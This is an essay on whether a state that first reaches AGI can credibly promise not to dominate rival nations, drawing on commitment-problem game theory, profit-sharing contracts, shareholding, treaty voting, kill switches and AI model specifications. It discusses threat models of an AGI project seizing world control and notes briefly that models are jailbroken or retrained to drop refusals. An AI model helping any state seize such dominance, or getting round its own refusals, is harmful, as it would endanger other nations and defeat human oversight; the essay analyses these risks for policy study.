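# Can the leading AGI power credibly promise not to dominate other nations?

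## Why a promise not to dominate is hard to believe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Several American companies are openly trying to build it, and developers in other countries want it too. If one state reached AGI well before the others, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. Experts disagree about whether such an advantage is possible, but the prospect alone gives other governments reason to ask what the first state would do with it. Under many plans for AGI, the state that gets there first (the leader) would respond to this concern by promising not to threaten other states' survival, even though it could.

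Most writing on the subject treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival that fears what the leader will do, but the reasoning applies to any two states in those positions. The rival needs a credible commitment, meaning a promise it can believe because, when the time comes, the leader will still have a reason to keep it or will be unable to break it.

Today a government that breaks its word to a great power usually suffers for it. The injured state can cut trade, build up its forces, side with the offender's enemies or, at the extreme, fight. These penalties work only while the offender needs or fears other states. A decisive advantage that let the leading power dominate others would also end its need for them and its fear of them, so the penalties that made its promise believable would no longer work. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the power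 shift problem. They add that a sum of money that looks enormous now may look trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed.

### War without a misunderstanding

The idea comes from the study of war. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so in principle some settlement would leave both sides better off than a war. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is bad information, since states hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but know that one of them will later have reason to break it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares this to a contract dispute. The parties would rather go to arbitration than pay for a trial, but only if the ruling binds the loser, and states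 have no court to enforce such a ruling.

This explains preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be at the other side's mercy later. In Powell's model, two states divide a yearly stream of benefits. Either can fight at any time for the whole stream, and war destroys a fraction d of it. State 1's chance of winning a war will rise by Δ next year. State 2 is still strong, so state 1 has to offer it enough to keep it from attacking. State 1 can hand over at most all of this year's benefits now. It can also promise generous shares in later years, but state 2 knows that state 1 will be strong enough by then to take them back. If both states care enough about the future, state 2 fights whenever Δ(1 − d) is greater than d.

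If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points in the rising state's chance of winning is enough to cause one. If that chance jumped from 50% to 100%, the other state would fight unless war destroyed at least a third of the benefits. A slow rise is much less dangerous, because the rising state's concessions each year can make up for the strength the other state loses that year. AGI is worrying partly because the rise could be fast.

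Fearon stresses that a declining state can have reason to fight a rising one even when both know each other's strength and motives perfectly and the rising state is not greedy. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders expected Russian power to keep growing. Russia might have wished to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon judges such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He claims only that this logic made Germany more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

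The prospect of a long future of dealings doesn't help either if the loser is eliminated for good. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit for tat can't protect them, because a dead man can't retaliate. Fearon's article does offer one solution, which is for the rising state to give away or limit part of the source of its new strength, so that others have less to fear. European powers once did something similar, called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to allow its neighbours gains of their own, and sometimes did.

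### The promise as a game

Patell and Guest adapt these models to AGI in the appendices of their paper. The leader's type is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. A restrained leader gains nothing from dominating others, while an aggressive one gains V_D. The leader moves first and sends a signal, such as a public promise with a penalty m for breaking it. The rival then attacks at once or waits. An attack ends the game and lowers each side's payoff by c. If the rival waits, the leader gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it lowers the rival's payoff by V_B. In the model, V_B is larger than c, so the rival would rather fight now than be dominated later. With the illustrative values c = 10, V_B = 100 and V_D = 50, the payoffs are as follows.

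| Outcome | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks at once | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Rival waits, leader keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival waits, leader dominates | −m | 50 − m | −100 |

If the penalty m is 20, an aggressive leader ends up with 30 by breaking its promise and nothing by keeping it, so it breaks it. A restrained leader would keep the promise without any penalty, so a penalty of 20 changes nothing. An aggressive leader keeps its promise only when m is at least V_D, here 50. Both types then make the promise and keep it, so the rival can safely wait even though it never learns which type it faces.

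A promise not to dominate cannot distinguish good leaders from bad ones, though people often want it to. An aggressive leader will make any promise that a restrained leader would make to avoid a war, because it gets at least 0 if it promises and -10 if it fights. Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive leader would refuse to promise if it dreaded leaving its advantage unused, say because the rival could catch up, so much that it would rather fight immediately. This holds only if the penalty is at least V_D + c, or 60.

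An expensive gesture of good faith made in advance, such as scrapping weapons, proves even less. Such gestures are informative in many crises, but not here, because an aggressive leader can match anything a restrained one is willing to spend. If avoiding war is worth 10 to either leader, and dominating afterwards is worth another 50 to the aggressive one, the aggressive leader would pay up to 60 to head off an attack and the restrained leader at most 10. Money already spent also has no bearing on the later choice to dominate.

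Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary politics can impose a large enough penalty for breaking the promise. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to gain from it. Foreign governments punish through later dealings, which a dominant state could do without. However, a country that could outgrow everyone else might gain little more from ruling them by force and would damage its reputation by trying, which makes V_D smaller than a frightened rival might assume. Patell and Guest consider this a real reason not to dominate, but probably too weak to make the promise credible by itself.

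### Leaders who change, and advantages that may never come

The argument so far assumes that the leader's type stays fixed, but governments change, and so do people who gain new power. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In their model, a restrained leader turns aggressive with probability p between making the promise and gaining the advantage. The rival's expected loss is p × V_B if it waits and c if it attacks, so it waits only if p is at most c/V_B. With the numbers above, that threshold is 10/100, or 10%. If p is higher, the rival attacks, even if the leader was sincere when it made the promise. The rival must therefore be at least 90% sure that the leader will stay restrained, which is a severe standard when the people who will be in charge may not yet hold office.

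The result assumes that the penalty m is smaller than V_D, the gain from domination. If m is still above V_D, a leader that has turned aggressive will keep the promise, just as any other aggressive leader would. Drift does harm only if the penalty was too small from the start or the gain has since outgrown it. Suppose the leader accepts a penalty of 60 when domination looks worth 50, and AI then advances until domination is worth 200. From then on, the rival can rely only on the leader's character, so p becomes the number that matters.

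In the game, the leader is also certain to gain a decisive advantage. A small extension, which is not in Patell and Guest's appendices, removes that certainty. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader ever gains the advantage, and the rival loses nothing if it never does. The rival's expected loss from waiting is then 0.3 × p × 100, so it will wait as long as p is no more than about 33%. The drift risk it will tolerate has more than tripled, though the leader's conduct and the penalty haven't changed. If the rival put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, it would wait even if the leader were sure to turn aggressive.

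This is why doubt makes reassurance easier. Patell and Guest argue, without using numbers, that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course for one, and whether Washington would want to use it, and that each doubt lowers the reassurance the rival needs. The rival may also expect to catch up, which would make domination temporary. If that reduces its loss from 100 to 50, the drift limit rises from 10% to 20%, even if the advantage is certain.

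The reverse also holds, and Powell gives a historical example. In the later 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. As it became more convinced that it could not satisfy him, it grew more willing to fight. A rival that becomes surer that the leading power will gain an AI advantage may also become more willing to fight.

### Whether the advantage is possible

People disagree about how high the rival should put that 30%. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation, presents the case that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Whoever runs the project must decide what rules the AI will follow. If developers can make AI follow rules reliably, the obvious arrangement is to give final authority to the project's governing board, which would then control the AI and the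 later systems it helps to build. If AI progress then sped up enormously, in what is called an intelligence explosion, the project would soon have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. With that it might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a competing system. It would then hand power back only if it chose to.

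Forethought calls these possibilities speculative. They depend on how fast the explosion goes, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outsiders, and Forethought argues that nobody can rule out high values for all three. It also says that governments could resist. The home government could take over a private company that grew too strong. Foreign governments could threaten war, or withhold parts needed for making chips, until the leader shared its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Forethought recommends large benefits and credible reassurances for countries outside the project, but is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power over it. China would then get income and a promise but few votes, so the whole difficulty of the game above would remain.

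Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to any such takeover. A state with submarines and mobile launchers can suffer an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that this protection depends on the high cost of countering it, and that AI could remove it by the mid-2030s. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI did most of the design and engineering and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack. The leading power could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop missiles that survived a first strike.

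Pimpale's own figures do not fully support the more than tenfold fall in costs that the example needs. At the two rocket companies in the article, research and overheads make up between half and 70% of spending. Even if AI did all of that for nothing, costs would only fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. The rest of the fall would have to come from cheaper production work and components. For components, Pimpale points to star trackers, satellite instruments that can sell for over 100,000 dollars and may hold only a few thousand dollars of hardware. This is suggestive, but it is far from showing that the cost of a missile shield could fall as much.

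Fearon, writing thirty years after his article on war, thinks the whole project is misconceived. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that for one country to dominate, AGI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence, and that neither is likely. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same moment, which would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country and leave them there. Greater wealth would not be enough for dominance either, since North Korea has a tiny economy and its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion.

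Pimpale answers part of Fearon's argument. If AI makes the attacker's hardware much cheaper than the defender's, decoys and extra launchers may no longer keep pace. But cheaper hardware would not let a leader rehearse the attack, so it would have to stake its own cities on an untested plan. On present evidence, Fearon has the stronger argument about nuclear-armed states. He concedes that AI able to control minds would change everything, though he treats the idea as fanciful. His argument is much less reassuring for the large majority of countries, which have no nuclear weapons, because he expects AGI to make conventional forces more effective against them.

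Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment also think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, a question they wrote about in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025. They told 80,000 Hours, in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), that if AI did end it, one state could gain an unmatched ability to coerce the rest. Their interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, also reports that they warn AI could make the nuclear world far more dangerous even if deterrence holds, by spurring arms races and giving leaders less time to respond.

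A more general objection, which has little to do with nuclear weapons, is that having AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail. That would slow the shift in power, and in Powell's model a slower shift is easier to settle peacefully. But Patell and Guest note that a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one, because capable AI helps to build its successors.

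### Fear of an advantage that may not exist

The rival decides based on its beliefs, such as the 30% in the example, whether or not they match what is technically possible. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst with a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. Even if a disarming strike were impossible, a government might attack because it thought its enemy was close to being able to launch one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as itself a danger to the United States, because it drives an all-out race.

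Beliefs of this kind can be far from the facts. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers saw the company's success as a sign of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote. The worry is mutual. CNAS advises the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

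A preventive attack also need not be a full-scale war. Mueller's chapter covers cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes, and some of these would leave the attacker little worse off, which means a small c in the game. If c is 2 for sabotage instead of 10, the drift risk the rival will tolerate falls from 10% to 2%, again assuming the advantage is certain. An all-out nuclear exchange might be nearly as bad for the rival as domination, so it would tolerate almost any risk to avoid one. A doubtful promise is therefore least able to prevent limited attacks, and the remaining danger is that one of them escalates.

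Timing adds to the pressure. Pimpale expects interference with the leader's AI to work only early, before the lead has grown large, which is also when the rival knows least about whether a decisive advantage is coming. The game has a single moment of decision, whereas a real government could delay and watch for signs. It is unclear which signs, though, since CNAS thinks the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct or visible event.

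Even so, an attack would not be the obvious choice for China. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of it. Mueller also suggests that China might doubt the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. If China thought this way, placing spies in American labs would be more useful to it than attacking them.

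## Binding the leader with contracts, shares and votes

Contracts, shareholdings and voting rules often let partners cooperate without trusting each other, and several proposals would use them to bind the state that reaches AGI first. These tools need an enforcer, so each proposal depends on who could still punish the leader for breaking the deal once its power has grown.

### Sharing income or sharing power

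The proposals also differ in what other countries would get. Benefit-sharing gives them income, products or access to AI while the leader keeps control of the technology. Access to an AI model over the internet is a clear example, because the owner can cut it off at any moment. Power-sharing gives them votes, technology or physical control that the leader cannot easily take back, such as a copy of the model weights. Money falls in between, since a large income that nobody could stop would let a country buy power of its own.

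The difference matters most when the leader asks a rival to give up its own AGI work. In the earlier game, the rival would tolerate a 20% risk of aggression if it had a prospect of catching up, but only 10% without one. A rival that stops its own work loses that prospect. For it to tolerate a 20% risk again, the leader would have to pay it 10 for stopping, as much as it would lose in a war. If the payments came only later, the leader would have to promise 12.5, because an aggressive leader would cancel them. A rival that was certain of aggression would not accept any promise of later payments, however large. Power-sharing can help even then, because it makes domination harder whatever the leader wants.

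### A contract to give away profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) is the best-developed proposal for sharing benefits by contract. It suggests that AI companies, well before they earn unusual profits, sign a binding agreement to donate part of any enormous future profits for the good of humanity. The amount a company owes depends on its yearly profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. In the paper's illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

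Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest. The total is about $488 billion, or a tenth of its profits. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company profitable enough to owe anything. The small payments at lower profit levels are meant to get a company used to paying and to give a court evidence that it intended to be bound.

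Company directors have a duty to their shareholders, so it is unclear whether they may sign such a clause. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts rarely second-guess directors but expect gifts to charity to be reasonable. The courts use as a guide the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, which is 10% of a company's taxable income. Payments under the clause could far exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the cost as it looked on the day of signing, when a windfall was improbable and far off. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, after investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been an absurd salary from so small a company, but granting the options was a reasonable gamble at the time. In return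 for signing, a company gets goodwill, easier recruitment and perhaps gentler treatment by governments.

This argument weakens as AGI gets closer. Once a windfall looks likely, signing the clause amounts to making an expensive gift, which is harder to defend in court. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect the clause to become less attractive to sign.

A signed clause could also fail because the courts offer no adequate remedy. English courts, for instance, usually award damages for a broken contract rather than order the guilty party to carry it out. Damages cover only losses that both sides could see were a real possibility when they signed, and judges disregard losses that seem too speculative. A charity that sued before the windfall arrived would have to convince a judge that one company was about to earn more than 1% of world output, and the company would hold most of the evidence. A judge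 can order a company to keep its promise, but usually won't if money would be adequate compensation or if the company got nothing in return for the promise. A judge also won't undo a sale of the technology to a buyer who acted in good faith.

Breaking the contract might then be cheaper than keeping it. If keeping it costs $488 billion, and breaking it brings only a 30% chance of having to pay that amount, the expected cost of breaking it is about $146 billion plus legal fees. The parties could agree in advance that a panel of AI experts will set the damages. They could also require the company to pay in a special class of shares, since English judges are more willing to enforce a promise of something that money cannot replace. Both ideas would help, though the company would push to fill the panel with AI sceptics.

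A deeper problem, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, is that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the charities access to any AI that would help the company in court, but admit that this would not remove the danger.

Even if perfectly enforced, the clause would bind a company but not its government. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract cannot override taxes, so the home state could tax away the windfall first. They hope that nationalising a company that had pledged to share its profits with the world would anger other countries, but a dominant state could tolerate that. The clause also leaves the company in control of the AI and much of the money. A company that somehow earned half of world output would give away about 22% of world output and keep 28%.

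### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a similar pledge early on and later dropped it. OpenAI (2019) promised to cap its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and it expected later investors to accept lower caps. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The announcement left room for change: "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

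OpenAI loosened its profit cap before removing it. Press reports from 2023, collected in the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, said the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to remove the cap. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that demand for AI was much larger than expected and that the company needed easier access to capital.

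The new arrangement took effect that October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every owner now holds ordinary shares, with no cap on what they can earn. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit had previously held about 2% and a right to all profits above the caps.

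If OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, the Foundation may well have gained from the exchange, but the pledge was meant for a much more extreme outcome. Once all investors had reached their caps, all further profit would have gone to the nonprofit. Its share is now 26%, plus whatever the extra shares add, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many there could be. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, roughly 0.025% of the value of its holdings.

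The law had some force here. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, won 20 concessions before they let the restructuring go ahead. According to Not For Private Gain, the most important are that directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security, and that the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. But the attorneys general did not save the cap, and they are officials of two American states. A foreign government that had counted on the cap would have had no contract to enforce.

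### Foreign shareholders

Other countries would have a firmer claim if they owned part of the company building AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to people, pension funds and governments around the world. In its main example, a single American company lists on the stock market, and even rival states may buy shares, perhaps up to 20% each. The US government could still block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell, ideally in laws and treaties.

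Part of Bostrom's case is that courts have tested property law for centuries, while a new institution for AGI would be untried. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to defend the company. Multinationals building in countries with unreliable courts already do this by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors. The plan could also start quickly because it needs no treaty, requires little public money, and suits the companies already building AI.

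Wealthier people would have more influence, and the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little say, but argues that a national project would be worse. On the Gini index, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything, he estimates that world share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. An AGI project owned by the US government would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity.

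China has the money to buy shares, but they might not carry many votes. Bostrom suggests several classes of share, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share, and would let the host restrict the classes with more votes to founders and to countries that accept common rules on AI. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, that 1% would have 91% of the votes. A country that bought a fifth of the company in one-vote shares would have less than 2%. Bostrom offers the vote numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely, but a host worried about security would be tempted to concentrate them.

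Bostrom thinks the AI industry is already fairly close to this model, since anyone can buy shares in Google's parent company. OpenAI is less open to investors and will not go public in 2026, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). It has explored giving the US government a 5% stake, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026). The US government could therefore own part of OpenAI before most foreigners can buy shares in it.

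The host government could also seize the company. The US government can already block foreign purchases, limit foreign owners' votes and make companies put its orders first. Bostrom notes that an AGI company would be a more tempting target than an arms manufacturer because it would earn far more and employ few people. He relies on rich and influential shareholders to resist a seizure. That works if the government takes everyone's shares, but it could take only the foreigners' shares and sell them cheaply to Americans, who would have a reason to support the seizure.

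Foreigners still lend the US government huge sums, which suggests they trust it with their property. But a government that wants to keep borrowing has to treat its lenders well, and a state with a decisive advantage might not need to borrow.

Bostrom concedes that even if the United States respected every shareholder's rights, China might still build its own AGI, because Washington could refuse to export the most capable systems. China would then collect dividends from a company whose best products it could not buy and might one day face in a war. He claims only that rivals would be somewhat less desperate if they held shares than if they faced a secret national project, which is plausible. He also means this mainly for the period before full superintelligence, so it does not settle what would restrain the leader afterwards.

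### The satellite precedent

A treaty would bind the government itself, and the United States has previously shared control of a strategic technology that it dominated. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. The United States had a large technical lead and could have built the system alone, but in 1964 it instead signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

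Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members would dilute everyone's share, but the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. The extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock on budgets, contracts, launches or satellites. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

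The United States, the dominant member, kept its promise to share power later. The interim terms also committed all members to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. The permanent terms capped the American vote at 40% and ended the management role of COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

However, the circumstances made this promise easier to keep. Washington wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to allow ground stations on their land. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States was trading away influence it would probably have lost anyway. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make that trade if its dominance in AI is growing, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage. Intelsat also didn't reassure the Soviet Union,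 which launched its own, much smaller system in 1971.

### Counting the votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this precedent into a detailed plan. It calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI" and describes the specifics as almost certainly wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

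The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not train very large models without permission or attack members, would receive 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Countries would have votes in proportion to their ownership, but companies and individuals would have none.

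With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass every ordinary decision alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, so the United States would be almost 15 percentage points short and would need allies. These decisions include the choice of company, the rules the AI must follow, the release of models and changes to the treaty. The plan's summary also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, which means six of the nine, so any four could block a major decision. The draft treaty omits this second condition.

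Without it, much depends on which shares count. The plan does not specify whether shares still count toward the total once companies buy them, or whether countries in good standing can vote without joining.

| Shares left out of the count | US share of votes | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | No |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | No |
| The 23% for sale, if companies buy all of it | 67.5% | Yes |
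| Both | 77.6% | Yes |

If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two thirds. It would fall short again if other countries bought more than one percentage point of the shares. But if the countries in good standing had no votes either, companies would need to buy only 12 points. The United States could also have two thirds of the votes at the start, since the project would sell the 23% in stages and unsold shares might not vote. It could then rewrite the treaty before most other countries had joined. Putting the founders' condition into the treaty would fix this, at least on paper.

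Outsiders would have much less. A country in good standing that does not join gets income, access to approved AI models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Half of the 10% is divided equally among countries and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so if every country qualified it would get roughly 0.9% of the project. Forethought reserves board seats for countries with more than 1% of the investment, so China would not get one. The members also decide who is in good standing, so they could stop the income. China would give up its own most advanced AI work in return for these benefits and the same promise it already had reason to doubt.

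Forethought would encourage China to join and buy shares, but the shares would not give China a veto. Even if China bought the entire 23% for sale and every country in good standing voted with it, the nine founders would have 67% and could pass any major decision.

The allies have leverage at the beginning. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips, and could threaten to withhold them. That threat weakens once the United States has enough chips or can make its own. The draft treaty also lets renegotiation wait until up to five years after AGI arrives, or 2045 at the latest. These talks could take place when the American lead is greatest, whereas Intelsat's members renegotiated as the American lead was shrinking. Besides votes, Forethought proposes kill switches and divided model weights in case the United States tries to take over.

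Other proposals would spread control more widely. A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would be a research project that many governments jointly fund and run. Bostrom expects it to be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies. It also would not by itself stop national projects. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else. Either could give a rival more say than Forethought's plan does, but the computers would still have to be in some country, and that country could try to seize them.

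## Giving other nations the power to switch the leader's AI off

Contracts, shares and votes restrain a leader only while it chooses to obey them, but another country that could shut down the leader's data centres could stop its AI whatever the leader's government decided. AI is unusually vulnerable to such a shutdown because it needs so many specialised chips, known collectively as compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres.

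A leader could reassure other countries by giving them the power to switch off its AI, or two rivals could give each other this power. A rival that wasn't given it could still prepare to sabotage the leader's AI.

### Keys and switches for the allies

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan adds physical safeguards to its voting rules. Half of the project's data centres would be in founding countries other than the United States, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed.

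Dividing the weights protects a stored copy from theft. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so once six founders had approved its use, there would be a working copy on American soil. From then on the other founders would depend on the kill switches, and American engineers would have plenty of opportunity to look for a way around them. China is not a founder, so it would have neither a switch nor a key and would have to hope that the Dutch or Japanese government would act to protect it.

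### Chips as a forfeit

Patell and Guest suggest a safeguard that a rival could rely on more directly, in which the United States would put valuable assets in escrow with a third party, who would keep them if it broke its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, an aggressive US government could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore favour chips, which can stay abroad indefinitely because their owner can use them over the internet. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone.

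As in the earlier game, the forfeit has to be worth at least as much as domination, but a large forfeit may soon become small relative to what the leader owns. Suppose the leader owns 4 million advanced chips and keeps 1 million of them abroad. If its total doubles every year and the forfeit stays the same, the chips abroad will make up only 3% of the total after three years. To keep a quarter of its chips at risk, the leader would need to have 8 million abroad by then. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the forfeit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But artefacts seem unlikely to be valuable enough to make a government give up world domination.

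The leader might also take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so the leader would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the victim alone. This would deter a moderately strong leader, but one that could disarm a nuclear power without warning could probably capture a few data centres as well.

### Weapons that cannot strike first

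Another of Patell and Guest's ideas is to limit the leader's weapons. In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that let them fire only in response to an attack. Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches, though these locks restrain individual officers, not the whole military.

A rival would need to know that the constraints were real and that they covered most of the leader's arsenal. If the weapons unlocked only in response to an attack, the test for an attack would also have to be hard to fool. The leader might fake evidence of an attack to start a war, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep the weapons locked. In negotiations, each side would favour tests that it secretly knew how to cheat. A limit on where a weapon works is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its own location.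 Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III nuclear missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. That missile could not be used to retaliate against the rival either, so a government that relied on it for deterrence would have little reason to accept the limit.

Purely defensive weapons can also help an aggressor. Fearon named a near-perfect defence as one of two routes to domination, and interceptors that fire only at incoming missiles could provide that defence. The leader could then use its other weapons without fearing retaliation.

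Patell and Guest's other mechanism would punish a first strike automatically. In the simplest version, sensors that detected an American first strike would cut the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar rule. If any participant reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic shutdown could include an override, but a dominant state might find a way to use it. Without an override, a false alarm could be disastrous, and an enemy could forge evidence of an American attack to disable American forces.

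The leader could escape any of these schemes by building new chips, weapons or AI systems outside them. Patell and Guest suggest that the discovery of such systems could also trigger the shutdown, but this would work only if somebody found them.

### AI that would refuse to help

The leader could also train its AI not to help dominate other nations. Developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how an AI should behave, and train their models to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these specifications. Even a rule that American officials could easily remove would be some evidence of their intentions. If every American system reliably followed the rule, the United States could not use AI to dominate anyone.

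Models are not yet that reliable. Users regularly get them to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply train a model to stop refusing. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that other people turned into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the rule. Patell and Guest consider requiring each model to pass the rule on to its successor, but this could make harmful goals hard to correct, and someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

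Even if the training worked, a rival would have to take it on trust unless it could check that the AI systems it could see were harmless and that there were no powerful systems it could not see. Patell and Guest make this point, using a distinction from Baker and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

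The rival can't tell from a count of chips what the models on them would do. To find out, it might use features built into the chips, devices that copy the data passing between them, or sensors that record their power use. The leader would worry that these tools were a way to steal its methods. The rival would also need to know that the model it had tested was still the one in use. Military systems would be even harder to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles, and these are the devices a frightened rival would most want to inspect.

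### Mutually assured compute destruction

The most detailed proposal for an exchange of holds is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In its recommended plan, "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They make AI research public and allow companies in many countries to catch up, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The aim is to stop any state from getting far enough ahead to dominate the others.

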